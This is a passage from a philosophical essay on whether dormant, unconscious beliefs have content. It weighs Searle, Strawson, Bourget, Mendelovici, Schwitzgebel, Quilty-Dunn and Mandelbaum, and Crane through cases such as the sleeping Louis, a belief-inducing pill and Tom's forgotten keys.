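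Kriegel adds a dilemma about what makes someone's conscious thought be about rabbits and not their parts. If some subtle natural relation between her neurons and rabbits does this, her unconscious belief could stand in that relation too. If nothing natural does, Searle has to give up the idea that intentionality is part of the natural world.

The dilemma leaves out Strawson's view that experience is physical. If he is right, the conscious thought may be about rabbits because of its experiential character, a natural feature that the unconscious belief lacks. However, he does not explain further how experience singles out rabbits.

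#### What does "potentially conscious" mean?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the conclusion instead, arguing that no account of "potentially conscious" makes the Connection Principle both plausible and strong enough to challenge cognitive science as Searle intends. For example, psychologists often describe early visual processing as representing edges and shapes, although people can't become conscious of it. Searle thinks such processing has no intentionality.

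"Potentially conscious" is difficult to define. On one definition, a state is potentially conscious if it is conscious in some possible world. Kriegel points out that an amoeba may be conscious in some possible world, so this requirement is too weak to mean much, and visual processing would probably meet it. On a stricter definition, a state is potentially conscious only if its owner could bring it to mind by trying. That excludes visual processing, but it also excludes repressed beliefs and temporarily forgotten names.

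Kriegel suggests an intermediate definition, on which a state is potentially conscious if the laws of psychology permit it to be conscious. A repressed belief would count, because people sometimes recover such beliefs, but early visual processing presumably would not. This is a sensible fix, though under it we can't be sure which states have content until we know the laws of psychology. Louis's belief is potentially conscious on any of these definitions, so the problem matters more for Searle's dispute with cognitive science than for the case of the sleeping believer.

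Pitt objects instead that Searle's account of unconscious beliefs contradicts a view Searle is committed to, that a state must be conscious to be intentional. Searle can avoid the contradiction if he means only that a state must be conscious to have an aspect in itself. His argument, if it works, then shows by elimination that the aspect of Louis's belief must come from a possible conscious thought, but it doesn't explain how a state could get an aspect, or anything else, from a thought that isn't occurring.

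### Bourget on derived content

Bourget (2010) gives a fuller explanation in *Consciousness is underived intentionality*. He calls a state derived if it must consist, at least partly, of other intentional states or relations to them, and he describes four ways this could happen.

The first is deference. A child who says "the barrister wasn't nice to daddy" may have only a vague idea of what a barrister is, but she has a belief about a barrister because she uses the word as the adults around her do. The second is composition, as when someone is in the combined state of seeing red and believing something. The third is matching. A thought may be about H2O partly because H2O fits a description in another thought, such as "the watery stuff around here".

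The fourth is the one that applies to Louis. Bourget says that when he is fast asleep he still believes that monkeys like bananas, at least partly because he would think so "with a certain conviction" if suitably prompted. That thought may have derived some of its content from other experiences, in which case the sleeper's belief is two steps away from the source of that content.

The other three kinds are easier to understand. A combined state has the content of its parts because it contains them. The child defers to adults who already know what a barrister is. But Louis's conscious thought about water isn't part of him while he sleeps, and he isn't deferring to it. If he never has the thought again, it is hard to say what his belief is related to, just as it was hard to say what salt is related to in a world without water. Bourget's best answer is probably that being disposed to have the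 thought is the only relation the belief needs.

Even so, as Strawson's red and fragile things showed, a disposition needn't share the features of what it produces. We use the same word for a cause and its effect in two very different kinds of case. A hot stove heats a pan, and the pan is then hot in exactly the way the stove is. We call porridge healthy because it keeps people healthy, but porridge isn't itself in good health. If derived content is like heat, Louis's belief is about water in the same sense as his conscious thoughts are. If it is like the healthiness of porridge, saying that the belief is about water is just a short way of saying what it would lead him to think.

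### The pill

A pill that made anyone who swallowed it think consciously that grass is green would be disposed to produce a thought with that content. If this disposition were enough for derived content, the pill would be about grass while it was still in the bottle, which is very hard to believe. A defender of derived content therefore needs a condition that excludes the pill but still allows Louis's belief to have derived content.

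It makes no difference that the pill is outside the body. If a surgeon put it in a capsule inside Louis's head, set to dissolve on Thursday, the pill would be no more about grass than before.

Requiring the thought to be a judgement does not help either, because the pill could produce a thought with any degree of conviction. We need the requirement for another reason. Schiller describes someone who often imagines flying from his office on the back of a dragon. He is disposed to have thoughts with that content but believes none of them, so a belief must at least be a disposition to think something in a way that commits the thinker to it.

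Bourget's sleeper has the thought only when something suitably prompts him, whereas the pill works on anyone who swallows it, whatever they were thinking about. But requiring a suitable prompt doesn't seem to be enough. A capsule could release its drug whenever someone asks Louis what colour grass is, and he would then answer promptly and sincerely. If he had only the capsule to go on, he still wouldn't know which crayon to use for a lawn, and a purple lawn wouldn't surprise him.

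The case lacks any connection with the rest of what Louis thinks and wants, and Bourget argues that such connections are part of what an attitude is. You can see a half-submerged stick as bent without believing that it is bent. Behaviour alone can't turn an experience into a belief, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires. He concludes that believing something involves dispositions to have whole patterns of feelings and other attitudes.

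This suggests that a state has the derived content that grass is green only if it would lead its owner to judge consciously that grass is green and would also combine with the owner's other attitudes, in many circumstances, as a belief that grass is green should. Louis's belief meets this condition, but the pill and both capsules do not. His belief that grass is green, together with his belief that the garden is mostly grass, leads him to expect a green garden. Together with a wish to draw the garden, it leads him to pick the green crayon.

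A stronger pill might rewire the taker's brain so that she believed for years that grass is green. Her new belief would meet the condition, even though she had learned nothing about grass. The pill itself would still fail the condition, because it would produce a state with the right connections but lack those connections itself. If engineers gave the pill all the connections too, it would resemble Strawson's hard disk, and a defender of derived content should then accept that Louis has a belief that partly consists of hardware.

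This condition seems about right, but it means that a state's connections largely determine its content, and many functionalists will say that they determine it entirely. If a state already combines with everything else in Louis's mind as a belief about grass should, why must it also be able to produce a conscious judgement? Searle's reply is the best one. He can say that the connections may settle that Louis has a belief about something green in the garden but not exactly what it is about, and that only a conscious thought can make this definite. So the case for deriving the content of beliefs from consciousness depends on the fourth step of Searle's argument, and in particular on examples like the rabbit parts.

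Brian Loar, Terence Horgan and John Tienson hold that a standing belief gets its content from its relations to a network of conscious states, not just from the one thought it would produce. This view also excludes the pill, and it fits the fact that a belief about grass affects what people notice and imagine as well as what they judge. But functionalists can ask the same question about it.

Searle sometimes says that an unconscious belief could itself be conscious, not merely that it could cause a conscious thought. This suggests a quicker way to deal with the pill, since no pill could become a thought. The condition excludes all the pills and capsules, but it may also exclude Louis's belief. When he thinks that grass is green, his belief doesn't seem to turn into the thought. The belief exists before and after the thought, and if it consists of connections between neurons, these presumably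 stay in place throughout.

### Could an interpreter supply the content?

In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel says that consciousness brings intentionality into the world, and that intentionality can then be "passed around" to other things. In his own theory, this happens through interpretation.

The idea already appears in his 2003 discussion of the philosopher Colin McGinn. A woman says that she is flying to the capital of Georgia and boards a plane to Atlanta. We interpret her as believing that Atlanta is the capital, though she may not be thinking about it, because this makes sense of what she does. Perhaps her unconscious belief has its content only because of such interpretations. But an interpretation also has content, and if it is unconscious, it needs a further interpretation to give it that content. The series can end only with a conscious interpretation.

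McGinn thinks it can end there because a conscious experience of a laptop presents the laptop to someone as well as representing it. An unconscious trace in the brain represents Atlanta only in the way that unnoticed footprints in snow represent a thief's route. Kriegel finds this description accurate, but he worries that if being aware of one's own experience is itself a way of being directed at something, McGinn has assumed the intentionality he is trying to explain.

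Louis presumably has his belief even if nobody ever interprets him. Kriegel's later theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, therefore appeals to a possible interpreter who is perfectly rational and knows every fact except the facts about derived content. An unconscious state has a certain content if this interpreter would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. The interpreter would know all about Louis's neurons, his habits with towels and his waking thoughts, and conclude that he believes that water is wet, so his belief has that content all night. The interpreter would have no reason to ascribe beliefs to a pill.

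This gives the right answers, but it is unclear what the interpreter adds. A perfectly rational interpreter ascribes a belief about water only if the facts about Louis support it. If the facts that settle the matter include what Louis would consciously think, then his own consciousness determines the content, as Bourget says, and we don't need the interpreter. If his history and behaviour settle it instead, we don't seem to need anyone's consciousness. And if no facts about Louis favour one content over another, the interpreter has no reason to prefer one either. Kriegel could insist that the facts support the ascription but don't amount to content until some possible mind draws the conclusion. But it is hard to see how a mind that doesn't exist could make that difference to Louis.

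### Mendelovici's self-ascriptions

Mendelovici thinks most of these accounts fail because intentionality is "just not the kind of thing that can be passed around" (quoted in Stratman's 2021 review of her book *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*). On her view, a thing doesn't get content by causing a contentful state or by being connected to one.

She makes an exception for ascription, because we can see it happen. If you are describing a robbery over lunch and say "let the salt shaker stand for the getaway car", the salt shaker then represents the car, at least for you. Road signs and words get their meanings in a similar way. Mendelovici's *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions* applies this to belief. It argues that we make up the story that we have lasting beliefs, and that making it up makes it true. On this view, we have only the lasting beliefs we have ascribed to ourselves, though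 Mendelovici doesn't claim that they exist only when we look for them.

According to *Primer, proposal, and paradigm*, Mendelovici holds that someone believes that the Acropolis is in Athens if they are disposed to accept that they represent this. On this view, Louis believes at midnight that water is wet because he would accept that he represents water as wet if he woke and considered it. Mendelovici doesn't call this intentionality, since what a state represents in this way depends on who ascribes the content and can be indeterminate. She thinks neither is true of a conscious thought. For those who want beliefs to have derived intentionality in the full sense, she recommends self-ascription as the best fallback.

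Her account easily excludes the pill. You could decide that the pill stands for the greenness of grass, and for you it would, but nobody would be ascribing anything to themselves.

It is less clear that merely being disposed to ascribe a content to something is enough to give it that content. If someone asked me tomorrow to explain a robbery, I might well use the salt shaker in my cupboard as the car, but the shaker doesn't represent a car tonight. Mendelovici, in *Propositional Attitudes as Self-Ascriptions*, defends the claim with a different example. Suppose you think that George is a bachelor without spelling out what a bachelor is, but on reflection you would say that you mean an unmarried man. Mendelovici argues that because you would say this, you already count as ascribing that meaning.

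That seems right, but probably because you already accepted the meaning and would only be reporting it, whereas with the salt shaker you would be making a new decision. But already accepting a meaning is a standing attitude, and the account has to explain standing attitudes. Mendelovici needs a way to distinguish reporting a meaning from deciding on one without appealing to beliefs that people already hold.

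Her account also has trouble with animals. A dog that hears a tin being opened seems to believe that dinner is coming, and presumably still has beliefs about dinner when asleep. But a dog would probably never accept that it represents anything. Bourget's account handles dogs better, since it requires only that the dog can have the right sort of conscious states.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

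The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement between the no-content view and the derived-content view may be partly about terminology. Most participants agree that a standing belief is some kind of disposition to have conscious states, but disagree about whether to call such a disposition intentional.

Stratman has the same suspicion about Mendelovici, and also thinks her view has a strange consequence. He believes all day that he needs to pick his daughter up from school at three o'clock, and the thought occasionally runs through his mind. On Mendelovici's view, he says, his belief would keep changing from intentional to non-intentional and back. This is less strange if we separate the belief from the conscious thought. The thought starts and stops, but the belief can stay the same throughout, without gaining or losing intentionality.

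Whether the dispute is verbal depends on what kind of derivation the defenders of derived content have in mind. If Louis's belief is about water in the way porridge is healthy, Strawson can agree with everything Bourget says about the sleeper. He can even accept that the condition excluding the pill determines which states we should call the belief that grass is green. His claim, like his light-show example, was only about intrinsic content.

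If derived content is like the heat of the pan, the dispute is real. Mendelovici defines intentionality as the feature we notice in our own conscious thoughts and want to describe with words like "about". Given this definition, whether Louis's belief has intentionality depends on whether it has that same feature, not on how we choose to talk. The case for saying that it does is weak. The pill example shows that causing a contentful thought isn't enough, and the connections that Louis's belief has and the pill lacks would explain why he acts sensibly whether or not the feature was there.

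In *Mental Reality*, Strawson denies Searle's claim that beliefs are unconscious states which are mental and intentional in themselves. But Searle also says that while such a state is unconscious, only "purely neurophysiological phenomena" exist. If Searle means phenomena that have no more content in themselves than a compact disc has music, Strawson thinks that he and Searle agree and differ only in emphasis, though the difference is not negligible.

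That seems fair to what Searle says about neurons. He holds that when we ascribe an aspect to a sleeper's brain state, we report only that the brain can cause conscious states with that aspect. Strawson accepts that the brain can do this.

Searle and Strawson would have a real disagreement if Searle thought that the aspect of an unconscious belief did something the neurons alone didn't do. His defence of the first step in his argument might suggest this, since he says that unconscious beliefs explain behaviour only if they are really intentional. But imagine two people whose brain states have exactly the same effects while they remain unconscious, though one state would produce a conscious thought about the evening star and the other a conscious thought about the morning star. Until one of these thoughts occurs, the difference in aspect doesn't affect what either person does. So Searle can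 say that the aspect helps us understand a person, as fragility helps us understand why a glass broke, but he can't say that it adds anything to what the neurons do.

They also differ in that Searle groups beliefs with conscious thoughts and leaves out brain processes that could never become conscious, while Strawson groups beliefs with those processes. This affects which parts of cognitive science each of them would call a study of the mind. They need not disagree about Louis, because Strawson can accept that Louis's belief could lead to a conscious thought and that his early visual processing could not become one.

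Searle and Strawson would disagree most deeply if Searle meant literally that an unconscious belief can become conscious. If Louis's belief were a single state that was conscious at noon and unconscious at midnight, it might keep its content, as a submarine keeps its cargo when it dives, and Strawson would be wrong to treat the conscious thought as something the belief only produces. But Searle also says that at midnight there are only neurons, and that neurons have no aspect. On that description, the belief doesn't keep its content while it is unconscious.

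## Is a belief a disposition to make conscious judgements?

Strawson, Searle and Bourget disagree about whether Louis's belief has content while he sleeps, but all three connect the belief with the conscious thoughts it would produce. On the simplest version of this idea, believing something is just being disposed to judge it consciously. If that is wrong, a belief must be at least partly something else, which might have its own content.

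### Judging and being ready to judge

Schiller takes the simple version to imply that if Louis believes that water is wet, he would judge that water is wet if he considered it. "Considering" here means only that the thought occurs to him. He doesn't have to deliberate, since someone who thought hard about a belief might end up rejecting it.

The conditional mentions judging and not just thinking because someone like the man who daydreams about flying off on a dragon thinks this without judging it to be true. Schiller takes his account of the difference from the philosopher Scott Soames. On this account, to think that a ball is red is to attribute redness to it, and to judge that it is red is to attribute redness to it in a way that commits you to its being red.

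Even with this restriction, the simple version gives people too many beliefs. Louis knows by heart that 7 times 8 is 56. He has never wondered whether 7,801 is greater than 56, but he would judge that it is as soon as anyone asked, so the simple version counts him as already believing it. In 1994, the American philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A person already has a dispositional belief, and considering the matter only brings it to mind. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a new belief on considering the matter. So Louis already believes that 7 times 8 is 56 but, until he considers the question, he is only ready to believe that 7,801 is greater than 56.

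Louis would make the judgement in both cases if he considered the matter, so a disposition to judge can't explain why only the first is a belief. An obvious suggestion is that he has stored the first answer but would have to work out the second. Paterson (2018), in *Doxastic Dispositions*, also argues that philosophers have credited people with too many beliefs by misapplying the distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief. Paterson still thinks that belief is dispositional.

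In a note to the 2002 draft, Strawson writes that problems about explicit and implicit beliefs "simply vanish" on his approach. He has a point, because if neither kind has content, we needn't ask when Louis acquired the content about 7,801. But remembering an answer still differs from working it out, and a stored answer looks like something that could have content while nobody is thinking about it.

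### Tom and his keys

Audi's distinction suggests that being disposed to judge something isn't enough for believing it. Schiller argues that it isn't necessary either. His example is Tom, who rides an exercise bike at his university's gym with his office keys in the cupholder. After his ride, he usually puts the keys in his pocket, walks across campus, unlocks his office and eats the energy bar on his desk, all with very little thought. Today he sets off but leaves the keys in the cupholder.

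Tom intends to unlock his office and knows that he needs his keys to do it, so Schiller thinks he believes they are in his pocket. But suppose Tom would realise that he had left them at the gym if someone asked whether he had them. Then he believes that his keys are in his pocket but is disposed to judge that they are not.

Schiller points out that Tom would probably say, "I thought I had them on me!" This is good evidence that he had the belief, because he isn't reporting a conscious thought. He may not have thought about his keys at all since he got off the bike.

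One reply is that Tom believed all along that his keys were at the gym, since that is what he would judge. But this belief would not influence what he does, while the idea that the keys are in his pocket would guide him as a belief normally does.

A better reply is that Tom is acting out of habit and has no belief either way. Schiller answers by adding details that aren't part of the routine. Tom might plan to fetch something from his car, whose key is on the same ring. He might choose his building's side door, which needs a key, over the front door, which doesn't. Or his office manager might have told him to get a key copied the next time he was out with his keys, and he might plan to do that after his snack. Habit can't easily explain these plans, and each makes sense only if he has the keys with him.

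The details also raise a difficulty, because the more Tom's plans involve his keys, the more likely he is to think about the keys and remember the gym. It is hard to see how he could plan to have a key copied without thinking about it. But the side door example works well enough, since people often choose a route without thinking about what they need in order to take it.

Schiller also imagines a day when Tom does pick up his keys and walks to his office in the same absent-minded way. Nobody would deny that he then believes he has them. Schiller's claim that there is no psychological difference between the two days is too strong, because on the first day Tom has a memory that a question would revive. But that memory isn't affecting his walk, so it would be odd to explain one walk by habit and the other by belief.

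The most technical reply is that Tom's disposition is "finkish", meaning that the event that should trigger it would also remove it. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a sorcerer will make a glass unbreakable the instant anyone strikes it. The glass is fragile now, though it wouldn't break if struck. Similarly, Tom may be disposed to judge that his keys are in his pocket, even though the question would remove this disposition before he could answer. Schiller objects that nothing in Tom's case is like the sorcerer. Considering the matter both triggers the disposition and changes it, so he doubts that Tom was ever disposed to judge that he had his keys.

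But Tom's search of his memory may play a role like the sorcerer's. The question prompts the search, and he remembers the cupholder before he makes a judgement. If a loud noise had interrupted him, he might have answered "yes, of course". The trouble with this defence is that people could remember or work out many things if they searched for long enough, so we need a way to tell which searches reveal what they already believed and which change their minds. In Tom's case we decide by looking at how he was acting before anyone asked, so we are using his actions rather than his judgements to settle what he believed.

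If Schiller is right about Tom, Tom's belief can't get its content from the judgement he would make, because that judgement has the opposite content. Strawson's comparison with the compact disc doesn't fit Tom well either, since playing the disc would produce the music recorded on it, while asking Tom about his keys would produce the thought that they are at the gym.

However, Tom is disposed to have other conscious states that fit his belief. He would be surprised to find his pocket empty, and he may picture himself opening the office door. So the belief could still be a disposition to have a range of conscious states, which is closer to the view of Loar, Horgan and Tienson. The case is a problem only for those who treat one conscious judgement as the manifestation that matters.

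### Belief as a broad profile

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, associates a belief with several kinds of manifestation rather than a single one. If Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, he is disposed to behave in certain ways, such as saying so when asked, going to the fridge when he wants a beer and offering one to a thirsty guest. He is also disposed to have certain experiences, such as surprise if he opens the fridge and finds no beer, and to draw certain conclusions, such as that there is something in the fridge.

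Schwitzgebel calls the whole cluster a dispositional stereotype. He thinks that believing there is beer in the fridge is just matching this stereotype well enough and in the right respects. He compares belief with being hot-tempered, which is just being quick to anger, slow to cool off and so on. There needn't be some further, underlying fact that makes a person hot-tempered.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Joe may be too stingy to offer anyone a beer, and he would keep quiet if speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls these excusing conditions because they explain, without casting doubt on Joe's belief, why he doesn't do what believers typically do. He also counts a general shutdown of the mind, so on his account Louis still believes that water is wet while he is asleep. Feeling that a sentence is true isn't enough for belief either, since someone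 may feel this about a sentence they don't really understand.

The account allows for people who match only part of the stereotype. Suppose Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't realise that Budweiser is a beer. Schwitzgebel thinks we shouldn't expect a simple answer to whether Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), he makes the same point about Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a black student makes a clever comment than when a white student does. He thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes all races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. Similarly, it would be misleading to call a computer simply stable or simply unstable if it crashes only after printing.

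Perhaps Tom is also somewhere between believing and not believing that he has his keys. Schiller replies that in the standard cases, people sincerely endorse one thing while acting as if they believed another, whereas Tom doesn't endorse anything about his keys until someone asks. Schiller's description of the standard cases fits Juliet, but Ben, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, is more like Tom. Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed and realises he will have to take another route, but the next day he drives towards the bridge anyway. While he drives, he isn't endorsing anything about the bridge, and he would presumably remember the email if someone asked.

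Schiller has a better reply to those who think that all content comes from consciousness. If they say that Tom partly believes he has his keys, they still have to explain where the content of this partial belief comes from. They could instead say that Tom has what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an "alief", a more primitive state that can make people act against their beliefs. But if an alief is only a habit, it can't explain why Tom chose the side door, and if it has content, they have to explain that content too. Schiller admits that his objection doesn't apply to accounts that include behaviour as well as conscious states, such as Schwitzgebel's.

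Strawson could accept most of Schwitzgebel's account. He already says that the sleeping Louis has an enormous number of dispositions to behave in verbal and non-verbal ways. We use the sentence "there is beer in the fridge" to pick out a particular profile of dispositions, but it doesn't follow that anything in Joe has that content. If Strawson took this view, Tom wouldn't be a problem for him, but he would have to stop treating a belief as only a disposition to have conscious states.

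It is harder for Schwitzgebel to explain why the dispositions go together. He describes the stereotype as the cluster of dispositions that we are apt to associate with a belief, which explains why we group them but not why they occur together in Joe. If Joe's wife tells him that she drank the last beer, he will stop offering it to guests, looking for it in the fridge and expecting to see it there. It would be surprising if all these dispositions changed at once without a common cause.

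### Belief as a stored representation

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, think the common cause is a representation stored in the mind, with a structure like that of a sentence. The belief that tigers have stripes and the belief that tigers are orange share a part that represents tigers, which explains why both are about the same animals. You can hope or doubt what someone else believes, because the same representation can play a different role in each mind. It is a belief rather than a hope because of how the mind acquires, stores and changes it, and they think psychologists have to find out the details.

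They don't think all of a person's beliefs are in one store. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that it was parallel to a certain railway and that the railway ran east–west. These beliefs can't all be true, but Lewis could keep them because he stored them separately and didn't use them together. Similarly, Tom might have one representation of his keys as being in his pocket, which guides his walk, and another of them as being at the gym, which guides his answer.

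On this view, whether someone has a belief or is only ready to form one is an empirical question. Most people who believe that there are eight planets have never considered whether there are fewer than 127. If they have stored only the belief that there are eight, they should take longer to confirm that there are fewer than 127, because they have to infer it. This holds only if other things are equal, since remembering an old password can take longer than an easy inference.

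#### The evidence from psychology

One experiment that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on is Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith's 1959 study. Participants did a deliberately boring task, turning knobs a full circle, 90 degrees at a time. The researchers then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell people waiting to take part that the study had been fun. When participants later rated how much they had liked the task, those paid $1 gave it higher ratings.

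The $1 group gave the higher ratings, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply liked a task more when they got a bigger reward. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the result by a conflict between beliefs. Twenty dollars was a lot of money in 1959 and seemed a good enough reason to lie. The people who got $1 had no such excuse, so their belief that they had lied conflicted with their belief that they were good people. Without realising it, they escaped this unpleasant conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

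The result doesn't directly show how anyone stores a belief. The participants may have worked out their opinion as an onlooker would, reasoning that they couldn't have minded the task much if they were willing to praise it for a dollar. But that would still be a kind of reasoning, and a list of dispositions doesn't explain how people reason.

Another study, by Jack Brehm, is less convincing. In studies of this kind, people rank things such as household appliances and then choose between two that they ranked close together. When they rank everything again, they put the one they chose higher than before and the one they rejected lower. This happens even in people with amnesia who can't remember the first ranking. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this as evidence that people unconsciously justify their choices. But someone who ranks two appliances sixth and seventh may have slightly preferred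 the seventh all along. If so, the choice reveals this preference, and the second ranking may just record it more accurately.

Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) ran the experiment that bears most directly on the structure of thought. Participants read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The researchers then showed them a 3 subliminally, so that they weren't aware of seeing it. This made it easier for them to respond to an 8, but a subliminal 8 didn't make it easier to respond to a 3. The difference matches the rules of logic, since "there is an 8" follows from the sentence together with "there is a 3", but not the other way round. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants made the inference unconsciously, and that they made it because of the form of their representations.

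Taken alone, this result could also be due to an association that works in only one direction, created by reading 3 before 8. The sentence "There is an 8 if there is a 3" could test this, because it has the same logic but puts the 8 first. And even if the participants did make an inference, they had just read the sentence, so the experiment is evidence about a process going on in someone awake. That process is more like unconscious problem solving than like Louis's belief at midnight.

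They also cite a simpler finding about playing cards. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. These are the same cards, so both groups are disposed to make the same pile. If the second group represents the task with two uses of "not", it makes sense that they take longer. Schwitzgebel could say that the groups have different dispositions, one to sort quickly and the other to sort slowly, but this restates what needs explaining.

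So the evidence for structured representations in active thought is fairly good. It is less direct for beliefs a person isn't currently using, though it would be strange if people built these structures from scratch every time and kept nothing like them in memory.

#### Causes, form and content

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that dispositions can't cause behaviour without help. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile; something has to hit it. Schwitzgebel could reply that the real cause is the basis of the disposition, but then he has to say what that basis is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think it can't be a type of brain state, because no single type goes with a given belief in everyone who has it. The remaining option is a mental representation, and if Schwitzgebel chooses that, he has accepted their view.

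This argument is too quick. Teacups and biscuits are fragile because of quite different structures, yet we can reliably predict that both will break if we drop them on a stone floor. Similarly, different neural structures could lead Louis and his neighbour to reach for a towel. But the comparison doesn't explain how beliefs combine in reasoning, and stored representations are much more helpful for explaining that.

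Defenders of stored sentences have another argument that bears more directly on content. Beliefs can be true or false, and so can sentence-like representations, but it is hard to see how a disposition could be true. Place's theory leaves this unexplained. But calling something in the brain a representation already assumes that it is about something, so defenders of stored sentences still need a theory such as Millikan's to explain how it came to be about tigers.

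As Strawson remarked, ordinary people also picture beliefs as little sentences in the head, not as dispositions. He complains that philosophers have taken over the word "belief" for dispositions and lost touch with ordinary thought without noticing. If he is right, calling beliefs dispositions won't show that what ordinary people mean by "belief" lacks content. But he doesn't think ordinary opinion is much of a guide. Neither do Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who expect the science of belief to clash with many everyday reports of what people believe.

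### Is belief ever conscious?

The British philosopher Tim Crane (2017) rejects the idea that we store separate beliefs. He thinks we instead have a worldview, an entire attitude towards reality, which may be less specific and less coherent than our reports of beliefs suggest. When we say that Louis believes that water is wet, we give a simplified model of part of his worldview. The model can be good even if no individual state in him has exactly that content.

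One reason to accept this is that beliefs are hard to count. It isn't clear, for example, whether you have one belief about your kitchen or thousands. A discussion of Crane's view on the blog Conscious Entities adds the example of people who believe that Parliament is on the bank of the Thames. They may understand "Parliament" slightly differently, so their views of the world aren't quite the same, but it is still useful to say they all have this belief.

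In *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, Crane also argues that all belief is unconscious. Schwitzgebel denies that there are conscious beliefs too, and his argument is like Ryle's contrast between running and knowing. Someone who believes that New York may not exist in 200 years doesn't stop believing this when the conversation turns to lunch. We also don't say "Armando is believing that New York may not exist", though we can say that he is guessing it. Schwitzgebel admits that grammar alone doesn't prove much, but the contrast with running is a good reason not to call the conscious thought a belief.

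If this is right, Louis's belief never becomes a conscious thought, so Searle couldn't say that it keeps its content by being a single state that is sometimes conscious and sometimes not. But a belief could still be a disposition that leads to conscious thoughts as well as actions.

Crane's view is an attractive way to describe Tom. The model that best predicts his walk is that he believes his keys are in his pocket, and the model that best predicts his answer is that he believes they are at the gym. We needn't suppose that one of these models is the correct one. Crane disagrees with Strawson about Louis, because he thinks the unconscious does represent the world. But he doesn't think Louis must have a separate state that represents only that water is wet.

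Conscious Entities objects that Crane sets out to explain how beliefs are about the world but ends up assuming that they are, because a worldview is already a representation of the world. The objection seems fair, since Crane explains how our reports of beliefs relate to a worldview but not what makes it a view of the world.

Another problem is his view that conscious thoughts have more determinate content than unconscious beliefs. *The Indeterminacy of Unconscious Belief* argues that his reasons for denying that unconscious beliefs have determinate content actually support the view that they represent the world in the same way as conscious attitudes. For example, someone may consciously think that Parliament is on the Thames without having settled whether "Parliament" means a building or an institution. If indeterminacy of this kind doesn't stop a conscious thought from being about Parliament,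 it shouldn't stop an unconscious belief from being about it either.

### Acting without thinking

Whatever beliefs are, they explain much of what we do. Suppose Louis keeps his umbrella in the hall cupboard. On Monday he thinks "it's in the cupboard" and goes to get it. On Tuesday he goes straight to the cupboard while worrying about his trip to Paris. We would explain what he did on both days by saying that he wanted his umbrella and believed it was in the cupboard. It is natural to conclude that the belief had this content on Tuesday as well as on Monday.

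Strawson replies, as he does in the case of the towel, that everything that matters causally about content can be present without consciousness. In the 2002 draft, he says that experience adds only "itself". So the structure in Louis's brain would take him to the cupboard whether or not it was about the cupboard.

Even if the structure is enough to get Louis to the cupboard on Tuesday, his conscious thought may have caused him to go there on Monday. Something else could have had the same effect, but the thought may still have been the cause, just as a lamp that can run on a battery may be running on the mains. Since Strawson thinks that experience is physical, he has no special difficulty in saying that it has effects.

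The stored-sentence view gives Strawson some unexpected support. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain unconscious inference by the form of the representations involved. If the mind moves from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" because of their form, it would make the same inference whatever "P" and "Q" were about. So even on their view, the content needn't cause the inference.

Content may still explain why Louis has this structure and not another. He has a structure that sends him to the hall cupboard because he put his umbrella there. Strawson could compare the structure to a worn path across a field. The path leads to a gate because earlier walkers were going there, and it helps later walkers find the gate, but few people would say that the path is about the gate.

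The comparison is good up to a point, but a path doesn't combine with other information the way a belief does. If Louis believes his umbrella is in the cupboard and then hears that his sister has moved everything from the cupboard to the attic, we can easily predict that he will go to the attic.

Strawson can accept this, because he thinks a report of a belief can be true even if nothing in the believer has the same content. So successful action doesn't refute him, although his opponents have a simpler explanation of why reports of beliefs work so well.

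Mistakes are harder for Strawson to explain. Tom ends up outside a locked door because he was wrong about his keys. In *Real Intentionality v.2*, Strawson says that we can get things wrong only because of how we take things to be in conscious experience. But Tom hasn't consciously thought about his keys since he left the gym. Strawson might say that Tom was taking himself to have them in the background of his experience, since he thinks that experience includes a great deal that we aren't attending to. This can't explain every mistake, because if the bakery has changed its hours, Louis can be wrong about them all night.

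Strawson could say instead that Louis is wrong because it is true that he believes the bakery opens at eight and false that it does. Nothing in Louis has to be false. But why couldn't a robot be wrong in the same way, if its dispositions and history were similar enough? The obvious answer is that Louis, unlike the robot, is disposed to consciously judge that the bakery opens at eight. But if Schiller is right, Tom isn't disposed to consciously judge that his keys are in his pocket, though he has been wrong about where they are since he left the gym. Strawson would have to appeal to other conscious states, such as the surprise Tom would feel on finding his pocket empty.

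## Is there unconscious thinking that is going on now and has content?

As Tom walks to his office without his keys, his mistaken belief is leading him to the side door, even though he isn't consciously thinking about keys. Someone could therefore agree with Strawson that a dormant belief has no content and still think that an unconscious process has content while it is going on.

In the 2002 draft, Strawson describes the view that anything with mental content must be occurrent but needn't be conscious. His slogan for it is "Real content is live!" He thinks the view deserves consideration, although his own thesis is that content has to be conscious.

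Strawson also mentions a variant on which an unconscious process can have content only if it goes on in an experiencing being. In *‘Mental’*, a chapter of *Mental Reality*, he explains that a being counts as experiencing if its state makes it capable of experience now, given the right stimulation, even if it isn't having any experience at the moment. Louis qualifies in dreamless sleep, since a loud noise would wake him.

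All three theses imply that Louis's belief that water is wet has no content while nothing is using it. They differ about unconscious processes.

| Thesis | An idle belief | An unconscious process in a person | The same process in something incapable of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content must be conscious | No content | No content | No content |
| Content must be live | No content | Can have content | Can have content |
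| Content must be live and in an experiencing being | No content | Can have content | No content |

### What counts as live

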